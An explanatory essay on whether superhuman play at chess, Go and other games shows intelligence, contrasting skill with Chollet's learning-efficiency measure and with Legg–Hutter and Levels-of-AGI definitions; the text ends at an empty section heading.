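# Superhuman game play as evidence of intelligence: skill versus efficiency of learning

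## What is disputed when a program beats people at a game

Computer programs play chess, Go and many video games better than any human. Researchers call this superhuman play, and they have disagreed for decades about what it shows. Some argue that a program that beats the best people at a demanding game has some of the intelligence that the game demands of people. Others argue that it has only skill at that game, where skill means how well a system performs a given task, regardless of how it came to do so. In their view, engineers produced the skill with computing power, practice and expert advice, while intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns something new.

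The standard example is Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. It could only play chess. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, pointed out that it could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

Two later programs from the company DeepMind made the question harder. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017, AlphaZero used a single method to reach superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Whether these wins show more than Deep Blue's did depends partly on how the programs acquired their skill.

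### Where the skill comes from

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, building a tree of possible games. The tree soon grows too large to follow to the end, so the program stops at some depth, scores each position there, and works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move. How well it plays depends on how many positions it can examine and how accurate the scores are.

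Deep Blue combined fast search with chess knowledge supplied by people. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that its 480 special-purpose chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match. In three minutes it could search every line of play about twelve moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and it searched some lines further. The chips scored positions using some 8,000 features chosen by people, such as the safety of the king or a rook on the seventh rank. A database of grandmaster games helped with the openings.

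This method did not work for Go. A player has around 250 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so the game tree has roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), scientists also had not found any rules of thumb that worked for the game.

AlphaGo learned its judgement from data instead, as *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes. A neural network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million moves from an online Go server. On its own, this network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. It then improved by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour through trial and error to gain more reward, in this case a win. It did this through self-play, meaning that it played against copies of itself. After more than a million such games, the improved network beat Pachi 85%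 of the time. It played another 30 million games against itself, and a second network learned from the results to estimate the chance of winning from a given board. AlphaGo still searched during the match, using the network that had learned from human moves to select moves to examine, and the second network, with help from quick simulated games, to score the resulting positions.

AlphaZero no longer learned from human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and learned the rest by playing against itself. Its learned judgement let it search far less than conventional programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the leading program, Stockfish.

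### Two readings of a win

The argument that a winning program is intelligent starts from what chess requires of people. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan lists concentration, calculation, pattern recognition, planning and several other faculties. A program that beats grandmasters must do something that serves the purpose of planning and judgement, and on this view anything that serves that purpose counts as intelligence.

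Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, took this view of Deep Blue as early as February 1996, when a previous version had just lost to Kasparov 4–2. In a New York Times report that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Simon said that human thought combines recognition with selective search. Deep Blue combined them too, in different proportions, and Simon was willing to call the result thinking. In further support of this view, Simon and Munakata argued after the rematch that most of the machine's improvement came from better chess knowledge. Its speed had doubled in a year, but each extra move of look-ahead multiplied the work by four or five, so the doubling allowed at most half a move more, while the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of play. This fits the builders' own account, in which Campbell and colleagues spent the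 great majority of the time between the matches on how the machine scored positions.

Many commentators in 1997 argued that a machine that searches blindly through millions of positions understands none of them. McDermott rightly thought this was a bad argument, because any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. If a grandmaster's insight came from unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier, that process would look just as blind when written out as a program. This reasoning answers the objection about blindness, but it doesn't address how narrow Deep Blue's ability was. McDermott himself judged Deep Blue to be a little bit intelligent, in an incredibly narrow area.

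AlphaGo gave the first reading better material. In the second game against Lee it played a move, now known as Move 37, to which its model of human play gave a chance of 1 in 10,000. Commentators took it for a mistake, and it helped to win the game. For Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, the move displayed foresight and an ability to get past imitation of experts to new strategies. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also sets a limit to the claim: true invention would mean devising a game as deep as Go, where AlphaGo had devised a strategy within one. (Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google DeepMind rates as equally improbable.)

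Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still deny that wider ability can be inferred from the skill. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the inference is safe for people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it; a program may have acquired the same skill in another way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed sides on this point. In a New York Times report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, he said he had once believed that chess required thought but had since realized that a player can bypass it, much as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott used the same comparison a year later to support the opposite conclusion, saying that to deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies. They disagree about whether thinking is an achievement that many mechanisms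 can produce, like flying, in which case Deep Blue did some, or one means among several, like flapping, in which case Deep Blue showed that chess can be played without it.

In its public list of questions and answers, quoted in *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997), IBM denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence and rated it less intelligent than the stupidest person. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that the machine's methods of searching and scoring came directly from AI research of the 1950s. Korf was right about the history, so AI research deserves credit for those methods, but this doesn't establish whether the machine was intelligent.

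A harder complaint for the sceptics to answer is that they withdraw each test as soon as a machine passes it. Hofstadter's change of mind looks a little like that. But the historian Thomas Haigh, in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, says that chess generally lost credibility as a test in the 1970s, two decades before Kasparov lost, when it became clear that the techniques that made chess programs stronger had little to do with general intelligence. It is reasonable to drop a test after learning that a machine can pass it by a shortcut. The sceptics would be more convincing if they said in advance what result would change their minds.

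AlphaZero's training method is general, but each network it trains is still narrow. David Silver, its lead researcher, described AlphaZero to VentureBeat (2018) as a step towards a general-purpose learning system, and *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to be both general and strong. But AlphaZero learns each game afresh, according to Google DeepMind (2018), and a network that has learned chess this way cannot play Go.

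Engineers have also applied the method outside games. Dean lists a gain of about 4% in video compression at YouTube, and AlphaProof, a system for olympiad mathematics. Hassabis presents AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer code, as another application of AlphaGo's approach, but Dean does not think it inherits AlphaGo's ideas. Whether or not AlphaEvolve counts, engineers adapted the method to each new use, and a sceptic will say that this shows the engineers' general intelligence rather than the program's.

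The argument has since moved to language models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence. Independent researchers responded that its record scores relied on heavily optimized prompts, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that October.

### Prior knowledge, experience and generalization

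Everyone in these exchanges accepts the scores, but they disagree about how the programs achieved them. An everyday example can introduce the few terms needed to explain the disagreement.

Two people pass a driving test with the same marks. One had driven tractors for years and needed ten lessons. The other had never driven and needed thirty. The marks measure their skill. What the first person learned from driving tractors is prior knowledge, which is whatever a learner brings to a task before starting to practise it, whether inborn, built in or learned earlier. The lessons are experience, the information a learner receives from the task itself.

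We cannot tell which driver learns better from their marks or the number of lessons they took, because the farmer's child started with more prior knowledge and experience. To compare them, we would need to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a learner gains from a given amount of both. We also cannot tell from the marks how either driver will manage on ice. Generalization is the ability to perform well in situations that differ from those met in training, and two drivers with equal marks may differ a great deal in it.

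In these terms, Deep Blue relied almost entirely on prior knowledge from its builders, while AlphaZero started with almost none and learned from experience instead. Their scores alone would not show this difference.

### Four ways to change a game

Deep Blue and AlphaGo played games whose rules and goal are the same in training and in testing. An experimenter has to change something between training and testing to find out whether a skill carries over to other conditions. Claims that a game program "generalizes" can refer to changes of very different sizes.

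A new level keeps the rules and the goal but changes the layout, like another maze in a maze game. The equivalent in board games is a new position. Both programs handled positions that nobody had seen before, so neither was merely replaying stored games. But the developers knew what sort of position to expect. In video games, developers may even have the software that generates the levels, which, as Chollet notes, lets them train a program on as many levels as they like.

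In a rule variant of chess where knights moved three squares forward instead of two, Deep Blue would have needed new chips, because its designers had built the legal moves into its hardware. A grandmaster could start playing at once, though less well than before. AlphaZero would need new training, which DeepMind later gave it for nine variants of chess.

An unfamiliar opponent plays the same game, but in a way the program did not meet in training. Programs trained by self-play are at risk because they have only ever faced themselves. OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. According to Chollet, within days of the public gaining access to it, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Researchers use the term "brittleness" for such a large loss of performance after a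 small change in the game or the opponent.

A new game has its own rules and goal, and in the hardest version nobody tells the player what they are. Deep Blue could not play a new game at all. AlphaZero's method could learn another board game if someone supplied the rules and ran the training again. Dean describes its successor, MuZero, as learning to plan without the rules, but it still needed another training run for each new game.

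An experiment that makes any of these changes tests the training method if the system may practise afterwards, and the player that the training produced if it may not. People improve with practice too, so a fair comparison has to fix how much practice each side gets.

### What "efficiency" can refer to

A claim that one player is more efficient than another is incomplete until it names a cost, and at least four are in use.

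One measure of learning efficiency is the number of games or actions a player needs. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. AlphaGo played 30 million games against itself just to train the network that scored positions. In an unfamiliar game, the player learns while playing, so the number of actions it takes to finish a level reflects both learning and playing.

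Ranking players by computation gives a different order. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the search rate in the 1997 match at 200 million positions a second for Deep Blue and two for Kasparov. AlphaZero looks more efficient than Stockfish by this measure, but the measure leaves out the computation used to train AlphaZero.

Cost tracks computation only loosely, because hardware gets cheaper and programs get better. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, notes that a smartphone chess app can now be stronger than Deep Blue. The price of that level of skill fell sharply in about twenty years, but this is very weak evidence about whether machines had become better learners.

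Knowledge supplied beforehand is the hardest input to measure. There is no common unit for Deep Blue's 8,000 features, the 30 million human moves used to train AlphaGo, and the bare rules given to AlphaZero, let alone for the schooling and chess books behind a human champion. Supplying less knowledge also often means using more of another resource. AlphaZero, for example, used no human games but had to make up for them with self-play.

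Skill-acquisition efficiency takes account of prior knowledge and experience, but not computation or money. A system that mastered a new game in fifty moves, starting with little knowledge, would score very well on this measure even if each move used an enormous amount of electricity.

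## Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by efficiency of learning

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed that researchers define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. He gave an argument for this definition, a formula to make it exact, and a way to test for such efficiency in games. The argument has held up better than the formula, which some of his critics reject even though they accept the argument.

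### From skill at chess to efficiency of learning

Chollet considers skill at chess some evidence of intelligence in people, because they have only general abilities to learn it with and can play only a limited number of games in a lifetime. A person who becomes strong under these limits has probably learned efficiently.

Neither limit applies to a machine, because developers can write much of the solution into it or let it practise for longer than any human life. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. He thinks early AI researchers wrongly inferred that general abilities are necessary for playing chess from the fact that they are sufficient for learning it. The researchers therefore expected a strong chess machine to have those abilities.

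Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table, which only stores a response for each situation. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a table with the best move for each would never lose. A larger game needs a larger table, or a dense sample of positions and a rule that treats each new position like the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, the sample can be dense enough for the table to reach any level of skill at any fixed game. But the table becomes useless if someone adds a row to the board.

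This example has limited relevance to AlphaGo, because Go has far too many positions for anyone to build such a table. AlphaGo must therefore have got some of its skill by generalizing from the positions it had met. To find out how much, one has to know what the system started with, what information it received in training, and how far the test differed from the training. Chollet tried to put these quantities into a formula.

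### The formula

The formula has two versions. One credits each system with the highest skill it can reach. The other sets a level of skill that is good enough, and measures how efficiently the system gets there. Chollet recommends a fixed level for comparing two systems, so the second version is the more useful one here. Without its subscripts, it reads:

> I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ ( p · GD / (P + E) ) ]

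I is the system's intelligence. The main part is the fraction, in which GD stands for generalization difficulty, P for priors (prior knowledge) and E for experience. Chollet expresses all three in terms of algorithmic complexity, which for a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random coin tosses have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full record can print them.

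A way of playing a game can also take the form of a program. Take the shortest program that plays the game at the required level, and suppose that it is 1,000 bits long. The terms of the fraction are then shares of those 1,000 bits:

- P is the share that the system already contains before training. If a programmer who could copy freely from the untrained system would need only 900 further bits to write the winning program, P is 0.1.
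- E is the relevant information that the system receives in training, added up step by step. At each step only information that is new to the system counts. A lesson that the system has absorbed adds nothing when it comes round again, but a lesson that it failed to absorb counts every time, so E can rise above 1.
- GD is the share that is still missing when one has the best solution to the training situations and everything the developers built in. It is close to 0 if the test holds no surprises, and 1 if nothing in the training helps.

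The skill threshold, θ, is the level that counts as good enough, and skill above it adds nothing to the score. The task value, ω, is how much the tester cares about the task. A system might learn the same game from many different sequences of lessons, which Chollet calls curricula. The probability of a particular curriculum is p, and Σ adds up the results over all curricula with which the system reaches the threshold. Avg is the average over all the tasks the tester has chosen.

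The lookup table scores close to 0 under this formula, however well it plays. Its training has covered nearly every situation in the test, so GD is close to 0.

Chollet says one could also judge a learner by the computing power, time and energy it uses and the risk it takes, but he leaves these out of the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose two agents learn the same unfamiliar card game. All the numbers below are invented. The game is the only task and has a value of 1, and each agent goes through one course of training, with a probability of 1. The threshold is a 60% win rate against a fixed opponent.

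| Invented values | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate at the end of all training | 65% | 95% |
| Skill threshold, θ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generalization difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior knowledge, P | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience needed to reach the threshold, E | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Intelligence score | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Agent A's score is 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.60. Agent B is by far the better player, but its score is a quarter of A's, at 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.15. If the shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long, A started with 100 of those bits, received 400 in training and supplied the other 500 by generalizing. B had to see much of the same information several times.

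Giving B credit for its extra skill would not help its score much. If B needed an E of 3.9 to reach its final win rate of 95%, with the same generalization difficulty, its score in the version for highest skill would be 0.95 × 0.5 / 4.0, or about 0.12.

### What people know from birth

To compare machines with people, one also needs a value of P for people. Chollet sorts what evolution has given them into reflexes and similar wiring, ways of learning, and knowledge about the world. He ignores the reflexes as too specific. He does not want to subtract inborn ways of learning, since they are part of the intelligence that he is trying to measure. That leaves inborn knowledge, for which he turns to the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology. On this theory, people are born with four systems of knowledge or acquire them very early:

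- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and act to achieve them.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances and directions, and things can be inside or outside one another.

Chollet built a benchmark that requires only these four priors, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. A machine with the four priors and a person therefore start with roughly the same relevant knowledge, which is easier to arrange than measuring how much their knowledge differs. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games.

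Lacker (2022), in *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, doubts that this is the right starting point. Lacker suspects that "prior" is a mathematically convenient word for something human minds do not really contain, and finds it odd to require knowledge of colliding objects for puzzles on a flat grid. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, is more hopeful and sees impressive progress in psychologists' descriptions of core knowledge.

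Another problem is that the formula has no term to separate prior knowledge from an inborn way of learning. P covers anything in the untrained system that would shorten the winning program. A general method of planning would shorten it, so it counts as prior knowledge and lowers the score, although Chollet's own account treats an inborn way of learning as intelligence.

### A test with secret variants

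Chollet describes a test for games that does not need the formula. A system trains on a game, X. Testers create variants of X by changing its rules, goals or elements of play, and keep the variants secret from the system's developers. They then measure how much experience the system needs to reach a set level of skill at each variant. If two systems play X equally well after the same training, but one needs ten games to master a variant and the other needs ten thousand, the first has learned more efficiently.

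The secrecy matters because developers who knew the variants could train the system on them beforehand or program in whatever it would need. The result would then depend on the developers' work again.

New levels of X do not count as variants, because developers who can generate unlimited levels can train the system on so many that any test level will be close to one of them, as in the lookup table. Chollet distinguishes robustness, the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind, from flexibility, the ability to handle situations the developers did not foresee. A hundred new mazes would test robustness, while a maze in which the player has to stay away from the exit would test flexibility if the developers had not thought of it.

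Most research on altered games has not measured efficiency of learning. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues that tests of generalization in reinforcement learning mainly record how much a system's performance changes and ignore the process of adaptation. A drop from 90% to 40% on a variant reflects how well the already trained system plays it, but doesn't show whether the system would recover after five more games or five million.

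Some recent benchmarks come closer to what Chollet had in mind. *The Othello AI Arena* (2025) gives systems a limited time to adapt to boards they have not seen. For comparison, it also describes how a graduate student, a strong chess player with little experience of Othello, played the same altered boards. Within two games, the student had worked out that one board called for nearly the same judgements as the standard board and that another did not. This observation of a single player illustrates fast adaptation in people but does not measure it.

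*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests agents built on language models. It uses 20 game templates with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict what an experienced player would expect. The agent gets a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to discover the rules through play. Scoring covers five attempts, or ten in the hardest games. The counterintuitive rules limit how much an agent can benefit from what it has read about games, but they also put human players, who rely on similar expectations, at a disadvantage.

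Both benchmarks measure the skill a system reaches with limited practice, whereas Chollet measures the practice it needs to reach a fixed level of skill. The two methods can rank systems differently. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that learning curves cross. One student learns quickly until 90% of the material is done and then slows down, while another starts slowly and is faster over the last tenth. Setting a threshold of skill determines which student counts as more efficient, but a different threshold may reverse the result. Testers would do better to report the practice needed for several levels of skill, from acceptable to expert play. The choice of game variants raises a similar problem, since a system may need very little practice when a piece moves one square further and a great deal when the goal changes. The proposal contains no scale for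 such differences outside its formula.

### The quantities in the formula cannot be computed

Lacker noticed that generalization difficulty refers to the shortest of all possible programs that reach the threshold, and correctly suspected that a method for finding it would lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program could compute the algorithmic complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above one million bits. The longer program would still be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of less than a million bits can print. So the program that computes complexity cannot exist. Gurevich adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the right values.

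Gurevich also shows how much the result depends on the programming language. Theorists usually disregard this choice because switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant. But generalization difficulty is one complexity divided by another, and adding a constant to both changes the ratio. In Gurevich's example, the two complexities are 1 and 100, so the difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty rises to almost 1, so the same task goes from requiring hardly any generalization to requiring nearly the maximum.

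A million bits of overhead is an artificial case, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a language with very little built in. But an overhead of only 100 bits would raise the difficulty in this example from 0.01 to about 0.5, so short solutions are especially sensitive to the choice of language. Comparisons on a single task are safer, because if a new language adds the same constant to every complexity, P and E shrink by the same factor for agents A and B, and A's score remains four times B's. The ranking can still change if the language has a built-in command that shortens the program for one of them.

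Board games raise a more basic problem, because algorithmic complexity ignores how long a program runs. A short program can play perfect chess using only the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to the end. It would not finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe, but the formula sets no time limit. By this standard chess and Go have short solutions, and anyone who has the rules has nearly all the necessary information. These games are hard for people and machines because of the computation they require, which Chollet left out.

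In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a computable substitute for one of Chollet's terms. They measure what fraction of the hypotheses that fit a set of training data also do well on the test. The smaller the fraction, the more information a learner needs beyond the training data to find a good hypothesis. If one in 1,024 does well, the learner needs 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In practice they have to approximate the fraction, and they aim for general trends rather than precise values. Their estimates rank tasks in a plausible order. Tasks in which the learner sees only part of the situation require more such information than tasks in which it sees everything, and recognizing handwritten digits requires less than recognizing objects in photographs. This approach reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the result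 still depends on which hypotheses one includes at the start, much as Chollet's depends on the programming language.

Gurevich concludes that the mathematics is not essential to Chollet's approach and can serve as inspiration. That seems right, since Chollet used the definition mainly to derive guidelines for tests and acknowledged that ARC does not quantify generalization difficulty. Even Lacker, who saw little value in the notation, agreed that AI systems needed too much training data. His example was that somebody who has played a hundred first-person shooters will pick up the next one in a single playthrough.

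### Who chooses the tasks

A score under the formula depends on which tasks the tester includes and how much weight each one has. If agent A learns card games four times as efficiently as agent B, and B learns mazes four times as efficiently as A, which one scores as more intelligent depends only on the weights.

Chollet accepts that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that people are specialists too. They are good at finding a short path through a set of points but terrible at finding the longest one, although a computer can treat the two problems in almost the same way. Lacker makes the same point about physical fitness. Athletes seem generally fit because we judge them on things that people do on Earth. At an average location in the solar system, everybody's fitness would be zero. Chollet therefore proposes to measure a human-like form of intelligence over tasks that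 matter to people. Chen finds this too centred on humans for a definition that should apply to any agent, but an average over all conceivable tasks would not be neutral either, because most of them would interest no one.

A more practical worry is that the tests cover much less than the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Chollet makes a similar complaint about chess. Secret tasks and a limit on examples make it harder to acquire the skill through extensive training, but developers can still learn what kind of puzzle to prepare for.

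Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, sees a more fundamental source of subjectivity than the choice of tasks. Software produces behaviour only through hardware, and whether that behaviour succeeds depends on the environment, including the people who judge the result. The same software may therefore succeed with one body or interface and fail with another, so it is pointless to assign intelligence to the software alone. In a video game, for example, a program that receives a list of objects and their positions has an easier task than one that receives only the pixels. Chollet's framework can deal with some of this if the tester remembers to treat the interface as part of the system and count the knowledge in it under P.

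Bennett would rather judge the whole system, including its body, by the tasks it can complete, and would count energy as well as data. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete everything the other can and more. This avoids arbitrary weights but leaves many pairs unranked, such as AlphaZero and a six-year-old, who can each do things the other cannot.

### Systems that arrive well prepared

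The formula gives oddly low scores to systems that start out knowing most of the solution. Suppose the invented example had a third agent, C, whose developers supplied 900 of the 1,000 bits. If C received 50 more in training and worked out the last 50, its score would be 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.03. That is roughly a twentieth of A's score, although C needed the least training of the three. A system with the complete solution built in would score zero.

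Many people would hesitate to call such a system unintelligent. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model that reliably solves the problems in some domain and is then frozen, so that it can never learn again. By that paper's definition, the model is still intelligent within the domain, and Chollet's efficiency measures a separate dimension of intelligence. Much of this disagreement is about words, since both sides can say that the frozen model is very skilled and cannot gain more skill. The choice of word matters when people draw conclusions from it. An employer who needs those problems solved today should look at the model's skill. Someone who wants to predict how a system will do on work that nobody has prepared it for needs to know how it learns, and a frozen model's record in its own domain is poor evidence of that.

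Chen argues that the definition also gives the wrong result for people. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so intelligence would decline with age, which is not how anyone uses the word. Under the formula, an adult who learns a new card game in as many rounds as a child even gets a lower score, because the adult started with more relevant knowledge. A defender can answer that everyday usage mixes crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge, with fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists separate the two, and Chollet wants to measure the fluid kind. This answers part of the objection, but the defender has to concede that Chollet's definition covers less than the ordinary word does.

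Chen's claim that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power is less convincing. Chollet rejected skill as a measure because unlimited data makes it meaningless, and he put experience in the denominator of his formula so that needing more of it lowers the score. Chen also worries that researchers who pursued only learning efficiency might neglect systems that do a particular job very well. This practical concern does not depend on the mistake about data and computing power, but nothing in Chollet's proposal prevents anyone from building such systems or valuing them for what they do.

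Gurevich put the proposal to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but that anyone who offers a model should say which real phenomenon it captures. He added that no model is likely to match a notion as broad as intelligence. Gurevich doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

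Chollet offers his definition as a useful one for comparing machines with people and for deciding what to work on, not as the one true definition. Its usefulness can be tested, because systems that learn efficiently in a benchmark should also be good at learning new things elsewhere. When he published ARC, one of the weaknesses he listed was that nobody had yet shown that people or machines who do well on its puzzles also do well at anything else.

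## Definitions that count performance, however it was reached

One way to avoid that weakness is to test systems on a very wide range of tasks and ignore how they learned to do them. Several researchers define intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), in roughly this way, reasoning that people want a capable machine to perform well, however it learned. For example, a patient with a rare disease has no reason to prefer a doctor who learned to recognize it in two years over an equally good one who needed twenty.

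### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the broadest definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' definitions and condensed them into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

To make this exact, they treat every task as an exchange. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Nobody tells the agent the goal, so it has to work out the goal from the rewards.

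The formula adds up the agent's results over all environments:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. Each μ is one environment, and Σ sums over every environment a computer could simulate, including all board games and video games. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit.

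There are infinitely many environments, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. With these weights, an agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well on average.

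Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. If the shortest description of chess, including an opponent, takes 1,000 bits, a perfect record at chess adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the total, a decimal with 301 zeros after the point. An environment of 20 bits can add about a millionth, but Deep Blue scores next to nothing there because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this program picks the action that has brought the best reward so far, and otherwise it picks one at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

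Chollet agrees with Legg and Hutter that beating Kasparov took little intelligence, but for a different reason. He objects to how Deep Blue got its skill, while they object to how little else it could do. Their definition doesn't consider method, so even a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked across a wide range of environments.

### What the measure charges for

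Legg and Hutter consider it superfluous or wrong to include limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This is convincing about brain size, but Chollet's formula does not count brain size or computing power either. People do, however, consider the amount of practice when they judge intelligence. They call a student who needs one lesson brighter than one who needs twenty, even if both get the same grade.

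Universal intelligence does capture some of this difference. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between two actions, and the reward halves every round. After ten rounds less than 1% of the possible reward is left, so an agent that takes that long to notice the pattern gains little from it. Legg and Hutter note that the measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data. But it only counts learning that happens during the test. Its main difference from Chollet's measure is that it does not penalize a system for arriving after ten million practice games or with the solution built in.

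How much speed matters during the test depends on when the test ends. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that earns 0.2 per round while exploring for 80 rounds and 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads after that. The formula has no setting for this, because each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

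The weights have drawn criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. So a measure meant to cover everything gives almost no weight to most of what people find hard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is the only reason for weighting them this way.

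The measure also shares two problems with Chollet's formula. Nobody can compute algorithmic complexity, and its value depends on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments instead, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tries to turn the definition into a practical test. It is unclear how people would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human brain is so specialized for processing sensory information that some learning algorithms might do better. Researchers still use the idea as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score, over all computable tasks or some other very broad set.

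### Capabilities, not processes

In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, make a more practical proposal. They review nine definitions of AGI and set out six principles for a good one. The first is to focus on capabilities, not processes. They see what a machine can do as a separate question from whether it thinks, and as easier to measure and more important to the machine's impact.

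"Levels of AGI" rates systems by their performance and the range of tasks they cover. It rates Deep Blue and AlphaGo as "exceptional", equal to at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and AlphaZero as "superhuman", but classes all three as narrow AI. It classes the chatbots of 2023 as general, but only at the lowest level of AI performance, "emerging", which is about that of an unskilled person.

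Morris and colleagues mainly use the principle to exclude requirements such as consciousness or human-like thought. It need not conflict with Chollet's approach, because anyone can observe from outside how much practice a system needs. They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, since nobody can prepare a system for every possible use in advance, and they cite Chollet on this point. They treat learning as one more capability to test, alongside abilities such as knowing when to ask for help. But their levels specify only how well a system must perform, not how much practice it may use, so it is unclear how they would rate a system that needs a million rounds to learn a new card game.

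According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the framework lists what a future benchmark would have to satisfy but supplies no usable test. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to fill this gap with a framework for comparing AI systems with people across cognitive abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which is that Morris and colleagues class systems only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality instead.

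A more serious objection, from *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), is that a very large collection of narrow capabilities could nearly meet a definition based on breadth yet lack whatever the definition was meant to capture. Morris and colleagues offer a partial answer: testers should keep adding tasks, and if a system keeps passing, its remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter. This works only if the developers could not prepare for the added tasks, so testers need to know something about how the system was trained after all.

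### Reward and computation as sources of ability

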